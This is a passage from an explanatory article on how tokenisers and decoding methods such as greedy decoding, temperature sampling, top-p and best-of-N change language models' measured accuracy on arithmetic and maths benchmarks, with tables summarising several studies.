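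However, the fall to 0% may not be typical. In the paper's tests of number formats, a model of the same size, trained on the same range of lengths, scored 98% on plain nine-digit sums. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The ranking of the three methods across four tasks is better evidence than the exact size of the drop.

### Reversed digits and zero padding

Researchers can also help a model align numbers by changing how they write them. Reversal puts the units first, and zero padding adds zeros to the front of the shorter number. Here is a sum of two numbers with different lengths in each format:

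| Format | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8302080 | 9456 | 8311536 |
| Reversed | 0802038 | 6549 | 6351138 |
| Zero-padded | 8302080 | 0009456 | 8311536 |

In the plain format, one number starts with a millions digit and the other with a thousands digit, so the model has to account for both numbers' lengths to line up their digits. In the other two formats, digits in the same position from the start of each number always have the same place value.

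Reversal and padding both line up the digits, so adding one to the other helps little. In tests of whole-number and decimal addition by Yang and colleagues, reversal, padding and the combination all improved accuracy on longer numbers over the plain format, by similar amounts.

Reversal also removes the need to look ahead for carries. Yang and colleagues consider this benefit minor, because a model has to look past the next column only when that column's digits add up to 9.

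That is fairly accurate for single digits but less so for whole answers. About one column in ten adds up to 9. In a sum of two eight-digit numbers, at least one digit of the answer therefore depends on more than the next column about 52% of the time (1 − 0.9⁷). Only about 5% of such sums require looking three or more columns ahead. Reversal could raise exact-match accuracy a lot for a model that looks only one column ahead, but would add little for one that can look two ahead.

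Reversal did make a clear difference in another of the paper's tests, which used models with 0.1 billion parameters trained on numbers of up to eight digits. At ten digits, the reversed format scored 80% and the plain format 32%. Index hints, which put a position label before every digit, scored only 1% on their own, and adding them to the reversed format lowered its score from 80% to 6%.

Earlier work had found index hints useful, but it used a smaller model, with 25 million parameters, and trained it on numbers of up to 40 digits. Yang and colleagues suggest that their own models could learn to align short numbers without the hints. That might explain why the hints didn't help, but not why they did so much harm. Part of the harm may come from the extra tokens that the hints add to each number.

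### Changing the tokeniser during fine-tuning

If digit tokens and reversed numbers help a new model, a developer might hope to add them to an existing one. Yang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, which normally uses tokens of up to three digits. They fine-tuned it for 800 steps on a mixture of number tasks, with and without changes to the tokeniser, the number format and the position encoding. This table shows the accuracy on addition:

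| Version | Whole numbers, 1–4 digits | 5–8 digits | 9–14 digits | Decimals, 1–4 digits | 5–8 digits | 9–14 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 38% | 6% | 90% | 47% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned, nothing else changed | 95% | 65% | 12% | 96% | 71% | 27% |
| Fine-tuned with single-digit tokens | 93% | 59% | 5% | 33% | 30% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned with single digits, reversed | 40% | 20% | 4% | 35% | 30% | 9% |
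| Fine-tuned without position encoding | 67% | 4% | 0% | 37% | 6% | 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped most. The model with single-digit tokens still did better than the original on whole numbers of five to eight digits, although the paper states that no modified version did. It did much worse on decimals.

The likely reason is that the model learned about numbers through its old tokens. Llama had learned to read and write 347 as one token, but after the change it has to build the number from 3, 4 and 7. In its original training, those tokens appeared mainly as single-digit numbers or as the last piece of a longer number. Later layers therefore receive unfamiliar input, and the model has to learn a new way of writing answers.

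The fine-tuning method may have made this harder. Yang and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. They did not test whether longer training or changing all the weights would have let the model recover. The explanation also doesn't account for some of the variation in the results. When the digits were reversed and separated, accuracy on the shortest whole numbers was 89% without the position encoding and 40% with it.

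Changing a model's tokeniser doesn't always reduce accuracy. In the Pythia experiments, fine-tuned base-10 models matched base-1000 models on addition and beat them on multiplication, even though Pythia originally used multi-digit tokens. Each of those models was trained on only one operation, whereas Llama was trained on a mixture of tasks. The outcome seems to depend on whether the new tokens simplify the task more than they disrupt what the model has already learned.

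### Adding the value of a number

Another approach keeps the digit tokens and also gives the model the number's value directly. Dutulescu and colleagues put a special marker before each number. In "they have 14 apples", the marker comes before the digits 1 and 4, and a small network calculates the marker's vector from the value 14.

When the model writes an answer, it produces the marker before the number, so it has to estimate the marker's vector from its own internal activations. To prepare the model for this, training runs each example twice, once with the true vector and once with the estimate, which doubles the training compute.

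Dutulescu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 38 number tasks, with inputs of up to seven digits. Average exact match rose from 68.7% with ordinary digit tokens to 72.4% with the better version of the value marker. The gain was 9.5 points for one-digit numbers and 2.9 points for seven-digit numbers. An older method, which puts the digit count before each number, scored 63.3% overall, though it beat the value marker on numbers of one or two digits.

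All the test numbers were within the trained lengths, so these results are not evidence of length generalisation. Using the marker in large pretrained models is still a proposal. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* likewise reports training results on small models for its single-token encoding, which stores a number's sign, exponent and significant digits as bits.

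There are tests of a related method on pretrained models and longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* adds vectors with information about the number to the ordinary token vectors, and trains the model to keep that information in its internal activity. The model still writes its answer as normal text. These are the results for addition:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Number vectors added | Trained lengths | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
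|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | No | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Yes | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Yes | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | No | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Yes | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

The added vectors improved every model's accuracy on numbers slightly longer than those it was trained on, but the gain shrank quickly as the numbers got longer. With Qwen3, the vectors worked about as well as the column markers at 21 and 22 digits but much worse at 23 and 24.

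The paper also used a probe to look for the last digit of the sum inside Llama before the model wrote its answer. The probe found the digit 84.8% of the time with the added vectors and 12.7% of the time, close to chance, without them. Accuracy on longer numbers still collapsed, so having the right information about a number was not enough for the model to add reliably at new lengths.

### Language ability and cost

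Most of these experiments measure only number tasks, but a general-purpose model also has to handle ordinary language. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* (ICML 2026) measured both. It compared byte-pair encoding with three alternatives: a model retrained with controlled digit groups to imitate a model with a different tokeniser, a special encoding for numbers, and a model that reads bytes.

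None of the three alternatives beat BPE when the study considered arithmetic and language ability together. The comparison used the Pareto frontier, which here means the best arithmetic score available at each level of language ability. An alternative could improve arithmetic and still not beat BPE if it lost too much language ability.

This is a serious objection to replacing a working tokeniser for the sake of arithmetic, but a weaker one to digit tokens in general. A tokeniser can use BPE for words and still split every number into digits, as Qwen's does. Byte-level models also change how words are split, and a model that has to imitate another with a different tokeniser may suffer the same disruption as Llama did in fine-tuning. Settling the matter would require comparing large models that differ only in how they split numbers, an experiment that Singh and Strouse considered too expensive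 for academic researchers.

Digit tokens also make sequences longer, which takes more memory and leaves less room for other text. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this length as the trade-off for exact place values. The increase in length is small in ordinary prose, where numbers are few and short.

Zhou and colleagues think these costs explain why developers still choose multi-digit tokens. Developers train a model once, but users run it many times, so a developer might accept slower learning in return for lower running costs. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured how much extra training a model with three-digit tokens would need to catch up.

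## Why greedy decoding can give different answers under different tokenisers

Tokenisation affects what a model learns, but even two models that have learned exactly the same thing can get different greedy scores if their tokenisers differ. Greedy decoding picks one token at a time without revising earlier ones, so its choices depend on where each token ends.

### What a greedy score leaves out

Suppose a model writes a 30-digit answer one digit at a time and gives the right digit a probability of 98% at every step, independently of the other steps. Greedy decoding picks the right digit each time, so the answer is always right. Sampling at temperature 1 has to draw all 30 digits correctly, which happens 54.5% of the time (0.98³⁰).

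If the right digit had a probability of only 51% at each step, greedy decoding would always produce the right answer, while sampling would produce it about twice in a billion attempts.

If the right digit has a probability of 45% at one of the 30 positions and a wrong digit has 55%, greedy decoding always picks the wrong digit there, so its answer is always wrong. With the right digit still at 98% in each of the other 29 positions, sampling gets the whole answer right about 25% of the time (0.45 × 0.98²⁹).

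### The most probable token and the most probable answer

Suppose two models are asked to add 247 and 252. Both give the correct answer, 499, a probability of 40%, and give 500, 501 and 502 a probability of 20% each. These numbers are also made up, to isolate the effect of the tokeniser.

The first model has a token for every number up to 999. Greedy decoding compares the four answers directly and outputs 499.

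The second model writes one digit at a time. Only one of its possible answers, 499, starts with 4, so 4 has a probability of 40% as the first digit. The other three start with 5, which has the remaining 60%. Greedy decoding therefore picks 5, then 0, and then one of 0, 1 and 2, which are equally probable. Each of the three resulting answers is half as probable as 499.

Exact match gives the whole-number model full marks on this question and the digit-level model zero. The scores would be reversed if the correct answer were 501 and the models gave it a slightly higher probability than 500 or 502. The effect doesn't favour either tokeniser in general.

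Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives an example in which the greedy sequence has a probability of 0.048 and another sequence is more probable. The tokeniser determines which partial answers greedy decoding compares at each step. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers instead of one, would fix the digit-level example above. With two partial answers, the model would keep both 4 and 5 and end up with 499.

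Other decoding settings also affect the two models differently. One of them is top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and then draws from those. This table shows how often each model answers 499:

| Decoding | Whole-number tokens | Digit tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 57.1% | 30.8% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
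| Temperature 2 | 32.0% | 44.9% |
| Top-p with p = 0.5, temperature 1 | 66.7% | 0% |
| Top-p with p = 0.9, temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |

At temperature 0.5, the softmax squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. With whole-number tokens, the probability of 499 becomes 0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.571. With digit tokens, the probability of the first digit, 4, becomes 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.308, and the other two digits are certain, so 499 also has probability 0.308. Above temperature 1, 499 is more likely with digit tokens than with whole-number tokens, because flattening the probabilities raises 0.4 when the only alternative is 0.6 and lowers it when the alternatives are each 0.2. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 changes nothing here because it keeps every possible token.

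### Why sampling at temperature 1 avoids the effect

The two models agree at temperature 1 because of the chain rule of probability. If an answer x consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, including the token that ends it, its probability is

P(x) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation draws each token with its probability in this product, so it produces x with probability P(x). For 499, the product is 0.4 × 1 × 1 in the digit-level model and the single factor 0.4 in the whole-number model, so both models produce 499 with probability 0.4. If each answer has the same probability under both models, their expected accuracy under sampling is also the same.

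In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) makes the same distinction for text in general. Sampling one token at a time gives an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts, but choosing the most probable token each time may not give the most probable text.

The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so the proof must account for all of them. A model with a token for every number up to 999 could write 499 as one token, as 4 and 99, as 49 and 9, or as three single digits. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability of a text as the sum of the probabilities of all its splits. Sampling produces each split with its chain-rule probability, so the probability of sampling the text is this sum.

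GPT-2's vocabulary allows 78 ways to split "Hello, world" into tokens, and Vieira and colleagues found that the canonical split had most of the probability. Researchers disagree about how much the other splits matter in general. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found their share of the probability negligible and two that concluded the opposite.

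Temperatures other than 1 break the argument because they rescale the probabilities at every step. The probability of answer x becomes

q(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Each Z is the total we divide by to make the probabilities at that step add up to 1 again. The way the tokeniser splits the answer affects the denominator but not the numerator, which depends only on the answer itself.

In the example at temperature 0.5, the whole-number model divides all four answers by a Z of 0.28. The digit-level model divides them all by 0.52 at the first step. At the third step, Z is 1 after 49, where only one digit can follow, but 1/3 after 50, where three digits are equally likely. Dividing by this smaller Z raises the probability of 500, 501 and 502 from 14.3% each in the whole-number model to 23.1% each in the digit-level model.

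Top-p sampling also rescales the probabilities at each step, after removing the less probable tokens. Greedy decoding is the limit of temperature sampling as the temperature approaches zero, so it has the same problem in its most extreme form.

Karan and Du (2025) proved a closely related result in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They compared sampling at a low temperature with sampling after raising the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescaling only once. The two methods generally give different results, but they are the same when every answer is a single token. A low temperature therefore sharpens the distribution over whole answers in the whole-number model, but only over separate digits in the digit-level model.

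Two tokenisers can give the same answer under greedy decoding and still differ at a low temperature. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example in which the possible answers are aa (54% probability), ab (6%), ba (20%) and bb (20%). Greedy decoding gives aa whether it chooses one letter at a time or a whole answer. At temperature 0.5, answers starting with b come up 30.8% of the time if the model samples one letter at a time, compared with 21.3% if it samples whole answers.

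Keeping the model's distribution over whole texts intact doesn't necessarily improve the output. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024), Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues built versions of top-p and a similar method that rescale probabilities once over whole texts rather than at each token. With Pythia models, these did worse than the ordinary versions in most configurations.

### When the tokeniser makes no difference

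If one complete answer has a probability above 50%, greedy decoding finds it with any tokeniser, as long as the model always splits that answer into tokens the same way. At each step, the answer's next token is at least as probable as the whole answer, so its probability is also above 50% and greedy decoding picks it. In the first 30-digit example, the right answer has a probability of 54.5%, so greedy decoding would also find it with three-digit tokens.

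This guarantee doesn't hold when a model writes out its working, because the argument applies to the complete reply. A long reply can have a very low probability even when the probability of the final number is close to 1. Greedy decoding can then produce different working under two tokenisers, although the final number may still be the same.

The effect also disappears when the model is choosing between only two answers, because the odds at the first token where they differ are the same as the odds between the whole answers. Many of GPT-3.5's off-by-one errors were close to this case, since the correct token was the second most likely and few other answers had much probability.

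The effect occurs only when several possible answers start the same way, as 500, 501 and 502 do. If the digit-level model wrote the digits of each answer in reverse order, the four possible answers would start with 9, 0, 1 and 2. Greedy decoding would choose 9, which has a probability of 40%, and so give the answer 499. Only the first digit would be uncertain, so the model would match the whole-number model at every temperature.

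### Tests with shorter tokens and no retraining

Comparing two real models with different tokenisers can't isolate this effect, because they never give every answer the same probability. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this problem. It converts a trained model's predictions into predictions over shorter tokens, without retraining the model or changing the probability of any text.

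The conversion moves the probability of each long token to the short token it begins with. In the example above, it would add up the probabilities of 500, 501 and 502 and assign the total to 5. Banning the long tokens doesn't work, because it discards their probability. When Chijiwa and colleagues banned every token longer than one or two bytes, all the models they tested scored 0% on GSM8K, the set of primary-school maths problems.

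They also point out that the original and converted models can produce different greedy texts. In their small example, where texts are made of 0s and 1s, the original model writes 000, while the converted one may write 001, depending on how the software breaks a tie. Moving one percentage point of probability from the original model's token 00 to its token 001 removes the tie, so the converted model writes 001 while the original still writes 000.

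On GSM8K, the converted models scored about as well as the originals:

| Model | Decoding | Original tokens | 1 byte | Up to 2 bytes | Up to 4 bytes | Up to 8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | Greedy | 30.4% | 30.4% | 31.5% | 31.4% | 31.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Greedy | 26.0% | 26.3% | 26.2% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Greedy | 71.3% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 71.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Temperature 1 | 45.7% | 45.7% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 46.6% |
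| Falcon3-7B | Greedy | 76.7% | 78.9% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | Temperature 1 | 47.5% | 47.6% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 48.6% |

Falcon3-7B is the only model whose greedy score changed by more than two points, and the change of tokens may not be the reason. Its score also moved by up to 2.5 points at temperature 1, where an exact conversion should make no difference on average. The tests used an approximate conversion that considered only the 300 most probable tokens at each step. When Chijiwa and colleagues reduced this number to one, which should keep the output close to the original greedy text, Falcon3-7B still scored about 79%. Some other difference between the two set-ups therefore seems a likely cause.

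Versions of a model with different tokenisers can have similar average scores but differ on individual questions, because the differences can cancel out over a whole test. In one example picked out by Chijiwa and colleagues, the versions of Falcon3-7B with tokens of up to two and up to four bytes reached the right answer. The one-byte version made a calculation error partway through, and the version with tokens of up to eight bytes was wrong from the start.

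GSM8K is also unlikely to show a large effect, because its numbers are mostly short and the models write out their working. Long sums with no working would be a better test, because a model that is unsure of several digits spreads its probability over many answers that begin the same way. Converting Llama 3 to single-digit output on ten-digit sums would show how much its greedy score depends on choosing between three-digit tokens, separately from the effect of training on them.

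## Measured differences between greedy and sampled accuracy

In the tests of converted tokenisers, the decoding rule affected accuracy far more than the tokenisation did. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 1 lowered Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K score by about 26 points and Falcon3-7B's by about 29. Other experiments have found much smaller gaps, and one reasoning model scored much higher with sampling than with greedy decoding.

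Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared the two methods at a time when most evaluators scored only one answer per question. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, they took one greedy answer and 128 samples at temperature 1 from each model:

| Model | Greedy | Average sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5% | 83.8% | 0.7 points |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4% | 81.7% | 3.7 points |
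| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9% | 81.0% | 1.9 points |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5% | 73.1% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5% | 72.0% | 11.5 points |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 63.1% | 36.5% | 26.6 points |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 31.7% | 14.3% | 17.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9% | 42.0% | 3.9 points |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling for all nine models, but the gap did not vary consistently with model size. In the Yi family it grew as the models got larger, while in Qwen2 the middle-sized model had the largest gap.

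The gap between greedy and sampled accuracy varies enough between models to change how they rank. Qwen2-7B was 9 points ahead of Yi-1.5-6B with greedy decoding but about a point behind with sampling. GPT-4-Turbo came second to Yi-1.5-34B with greedy decoding and first with sampling.

The gap was larger in programming, where Llama-3-8B fell from 58.5% with greedy decoding to 31.8% with sampling, and small on multiple-choice questions. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, six of the seven models did slightly better with sampling.

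A single sampled run could be misleading. Llama-3-8B's best and worst runs on GSM8K were 13.4 points apart, and the standard deviation between runs was 2.5 points. Random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.4 points on 1,319 questions (√(0.25/1319)), so something else must have varied too, but Song and colleagues don't say what.

They also describe a question that Qwen2-7B got right with greedy decoding and wrong in 89% of samples. A boy's ten karate classes cost $60 in total, and the question asks how many he can miss before the cost per class goes above $10. He has to attend at least six, so he can miss four. The greedy reply ended in 4, but the model reached that number by subtracting a price of $6 from 10 classes. Exact-match scoring counted the reply as correct, so even this example is weak evidence that greedy decoding improves reasoning.

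### One sample, a majority vote or the best of several

Evaluators can turn a set of samples into a score in several ways, and the results answer different questions:

- Sampled accuracy is the chance that someone who asks once gets the right answer.
- A majority vote submits the most common final answer, so it measures whether the model produces the right answer more often than any other.
- Best-of-N picks one of N samples. If the evaluator picks with the help of the answer key, a question counts as solved when at least one sample is right.

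If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of N is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here is how three made-up questions would score:

| Right answer | Most common wrong answer | One sample | Majority vote of very many | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 40% | Right | 98.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | Wrong | 83.2% |
| 2% | 98% | 2% | Wrong | 14.9% |

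A majority vote is similar to greedy decoding in that both tend to select outputs the model gives high probability. But the two can give different answers, because a vote adds up all the different workings that end in the same number, while greedy decoding follows one working from start to finish.

Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B could beat GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K with only eight samples if they used a reward model (a separate model that rates answers) to choose among them. When they used the answer key to choose instead, Llama-3-8B also beat GPT-4-Turbo on multiple-choice questions and programming. They cite an earlier result in which Llama-2-7B, an older and weaker model, got 97.7% of GSM8K right when the best of 256 answers to each question counted.

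These comparisons are between many attempts by the small model and GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary score. The small model's samples often included a right answer, which is useful if something can pick it out. This doesn't show that the small model was as good at maths as GPT-4-Turbo, because even a 2% chance of success per attempt gives a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

Best-of-N scoring with an answer key is especially lenient in arithmetic, because a guess can be correct. On the sums where GPT-3.5 seemed to guess one digit, a model that chose that digit at random and got the rest right would score 10% with one sample and 57% with the best of eight.

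### Problems that every sample misses

Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, provide the figures needed to compare greedy decoding, sampled accuracy and the best of six samples on real problems. They tested four open models on 1,000 problems from each benchmark, with one greedy answer and six samples per problem. The samples used temperature 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. MATH is a set of competition problems, harder than GSM8K:

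| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Average sample | At least one of six right | Missed by all six samples | Of those, solved by greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GSM8K | 84.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% | 58 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 77.0% | 74.8% | 91.7% | 83 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 84.7% | 83.7% | 94.9% | 51 | 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | GSM8K | 85.7% | 84.7% | 94.6% | 54 | 1 |
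| Qwen-2.5-3B | MATH | 55.7% | 54.4% | 70.7% | 293 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 48.9% | 46.1% | 71.3% | 287 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 48.5% | 48.5% | 70.9% | 291 | 9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | MATH | 34.0% | 32.1% | 56.5% | 435 | 16 |

Greedy decoding scored at most 2.8 points higher than the average sample. Counting a problem as solved if any of six samples was right added 10 to 25 points. Confusing an any-of-six score with a single-answer score would therefore distort a comparison much more than using greedy decoding instead of a single sample.

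The gaps are probably small largely because of the sampling settings. A temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 both favour the most likely tokens, so the samples stay closer to the greedy answer than they would at temperature 1. Qwen-2.5-3B has almost no gap here on GSM8K, compared with 26 points in the converted-tokeniser tests. The two experiments differed in more than temperature, so temperature may not explain the whole difference.

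The last two columns are relevant to how developers select training problems. Developers often discard a problem as too hard for the model if no sample solves it. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether the model could solve some of these discarded problems.

Across the eight rows, ordinary greedy decoding solved only 52 of the 1,552 problems that all six samples missed, or about 3%. On problems like these, a greedy answer is about as likely to be correct as one more sample.

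To solve more of the missed problems, Zhou and colleagues overwrote the model's internal activity at one layer with, for example, zeros or random numbers as it read the last token of the prompt. They then decoded greedily. One ordinary greedy run and five altered runs together solved between 10.3% and 22.9% of the missed problems. Zhou and colleagues stress that the method is a diagnostic tool and that the unaltered model might never solve those problems in ordinary use.

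Six fresh runs of almost any kind would solve some of the problems on which six samples had already failed, so the alterations don't account for all of the 10% to 23%. A fairer test in the same paper kept the total number of runs fixed and replaced one sample with one altered run. This solved an average of only 1.66 more problems per 1,000 across twelve cases (these eight and four from a multiple-choice benchmark), and it helped in eight of the twelve. Sampling may therefore tend to miss some problems, but the evidence that there are many of them is weak.

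### Endless repetition in a reasoning model

Greedy decoding did at least as well as a single sample in nearly all the maths tests so far, but it does much worse with some reasoning models. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested two models of 1.5 billion parameters on six maths benchmarks. One, Qwen2.5-Math, is a maths model that writes fairly short workings, and the other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, learned to write long ones from a larger reasoning model.

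The paper's main subject is how to choose training problems, so it includes many versions of each model. Jiang and colleagues scored every version twice, once with greedy decoding and once with four samples per problem at temperature 0.6. These are averages over the six benchmarks, where LIMR is a set of 1,389 training problems:

| Model | Training | Average sample | Greedy | Change with greedy decoding |
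|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | None | 19.9% | 22.8% | +2.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math | All of LIMR | 40.1% | 41.8% | +1.7 points |
| R1-Distill | None | 53.6% | 38.7% | −14.9 points |
| R1-Distill | All of LIMR | 56.6% | 46.1% | −10.5 points |
| R1-Distill | 56 LIMR problems, chosen by one of the methods | 57.0% | 39.3% | −17.7 points |

For every trained version of Qwen2.5-Math, the average greedy and sampled accuracies were within 1.7 points of each other. For R1-Distill, average accuracy was 12 to 18 points lower with greedy decoding than with sampling in every trained version except the one trained on all of LIMR.

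When Jiang and colleagues repeated the same training of R1-Distill with different random seeds, the standard deviation of its scores reached 9.6 points with greedy decoding but never exceeded 1.7 with sampling. With 56 training problems, their own selection method ranked first of four by sampled accuracy but third by greedy accuracy.

They attribute the drop to replies that repeat themselves until they hit the token limit. When a model happens to write the same passage twice, a third copy becomes more probable because language models are good at continuing patterns. Greedy decoding can't leave the loop as long as each repeated token stays the most probable. The reply usually ends without a final answer and scores zero.

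Jiang and colleagues found that the question has little effect on a model's predictions once a loop has started. They compared the probability the model gave each token with and without the question. In Qwen2.5-Math, the average difference between the two log probabilities fell from about 0.1 before a loop to 0.001 inside one, where the model was predicting each token almost entirely from earlier copies of the repeated text.

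Sampling gives the model a chance to escape a loop. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 99%, sampling at temperature 1 repeats the whole passage only 60.5% of the time, and ten times in a row only 0.7% of the time. However, this experiment used a top-p of 0.95, which always picks a token whose probability is above 95%. Sampling with this setting can't escape a loop once every token in it has a probability above that threshold, so it must help mainly by preventing loops or breaking them early.

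Repetition doesn't fully explain the results, because both models were prone to it. On the training problems, 21.3% of Qwen2.5-Math's greedy replies and 22.5% of R1-Distill's ended in a word-for-word loop. A loop lowers the score only if the model would otherwise have found the answer. Qwen2.5-Math solved only about a fifth of the benchmark problems before training, so many of its loops may have occurred on problems it would have got wrong anyway.

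R1-Distill's greedy replies also had a much lower token limit than its samples, 12,288 compared with 32,768. A higher limit wouldn't help a reply stuck in a loop, but it could allow a long, valid solution to finish. Some of the 12 to 18 point difference may therefore come from the limit. Qwen2.5-Math had the same limit of 2,688 tokens in both conditions, so its comparison doesn't have this problem.

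An obvious remedy, a repetition penalty, can interfere with mathematical working because it lowers the probability of tokens already in the text, and working has to repeat numbers. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B did best on GSM8K with a penalty of 0.9, which slightly encourages repetition, and that its accuracy fell as the penalty increased.

Evaluators can also choose the decoding rule by type of model. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight reasoning models and eight others on maths problems in 18 languages, and specified greedy decoding for the open non-reasoning models. If an evaluator samples from reasoning models and decodes the others greedily, each group gets a setting that suits it, but the difference in decoding confounds any comparison between them. Decoding every model greedily would remove the confound but penalise any model that tends to loop.

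Averaging several samples suits such models better, because a question then loses only part of its credit when one reply loops. It also reduces the noise on a small test. PolyMath has 125 problems per language at each difficulty level, so with one reply per problem, a single looping reply lowers the score by 0.8 points.

### Models that show their working when asked not to

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models write out their working even when the prompt tells them not to and any reasoning mode is off, which blurs the distinction between reasoning models and others. Chain-of-thought means asking a model to reason in writing before it answers. Researchers usually measure its benefit by subtracting the model's accuracy when it answers directly from its accuracy with chain-of-thought. This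 misstates the benefit if the "direct" answers also contain reasoning.

Ariel and colleagues gave 29 open models the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the second, the requested baseline, it asked for only the final answer. In the third, the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left almost no room for working. They repeated each condition with 24 variations of the prompt and used greedy decoding throughout.

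In the requested baseline, 43% of the answers to GSM8K questions were longer than 16 tokens, with the share ranging from 0% to 100% across models. In a sample of these long answers, 63% contained at least one real reasoning step, while almost none of the short answers did.

The extra text raised scores. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the long answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models got 17.7% right when forced to answer immediately and 46.9% when asked to reason.

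The choice of baseline therefore changed which models seemed to benefit more from chain-of-thought. When Ariel and colleagues switched baselines, the order of gains reversed in 20% of model pairs on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. In a separate test on MATH-500, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points over its requested answers but 16.0 points over its forced answers.

The exact wording of the request mattered as well. This table shows the results on GSM8K:

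| Instruction about working | Answers longer than 16 tokens | Pairs of models that changed order between baselines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 49.8% |
| Give only the final answer, without any working | 43% | 20% |
| Do not show any working under any circumstances | 33% | 16.3% |

Examples in the prompt had an even stronger effect on length. Five solved questions with bare answers cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. In the requested baseline, the examples seemed to lower accuracy by 5.7 points. In the forced baseline, where the models could hardly reason anyway, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The apparent harm came largely from the models no longer writing out their working.

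The same thing may have happened in the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, who prompted models for only the answer. A model that worked through the columns anyway would seem better at direct calculation than one that gave only the answer.

To check whether greedy decoding had affected their results, Ariel and colleagues reran five of the models on MATH-500 with sampling at temperature 0.7. On average, the share of long answers didn't change. The gain from chain-of-thought fell by 0.2 points against the requested baseline and by 0.7 against the forced one, both within the margin of error.

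The check supports their conclusion about gains but is weaker evidence about accuracy. A gain is one score minus another, so if sampling lowered both by five points, the gain would stay the same. The check also covered only one benchmark and ran with reasoning modes switched off, which made the models less likely to produce the very long replies in which R1-Distill got stuck.

### Direct calculation

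Nearly all of this evidence comes from word problems and competition maths, where a reply includes dozens or hundreds of tokens of working. Sampling can introduce a mistake at any step, but the model can also phrase a step differently, or correct an error, and still reach the right number. A direct answer to a sum has only a handful of tokens, and one wrong digit makes it wrong. The gap between greedy and sampled accuracy on word problems is therefore a poor predictor of the gap on sums.

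Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, tested something closer to direct calculation. Half of the 240 problems were expressions such as (45−12)×3+7, and half asked the model to keep track of variables, as in a=3, b=2, c=a+b. The prompt asked for only the final number. Each model answered once with greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures, with no top-p limit:

| Model | Greedy | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
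|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B (base model) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (instruction-tuned) | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (instruction-tuned) | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |

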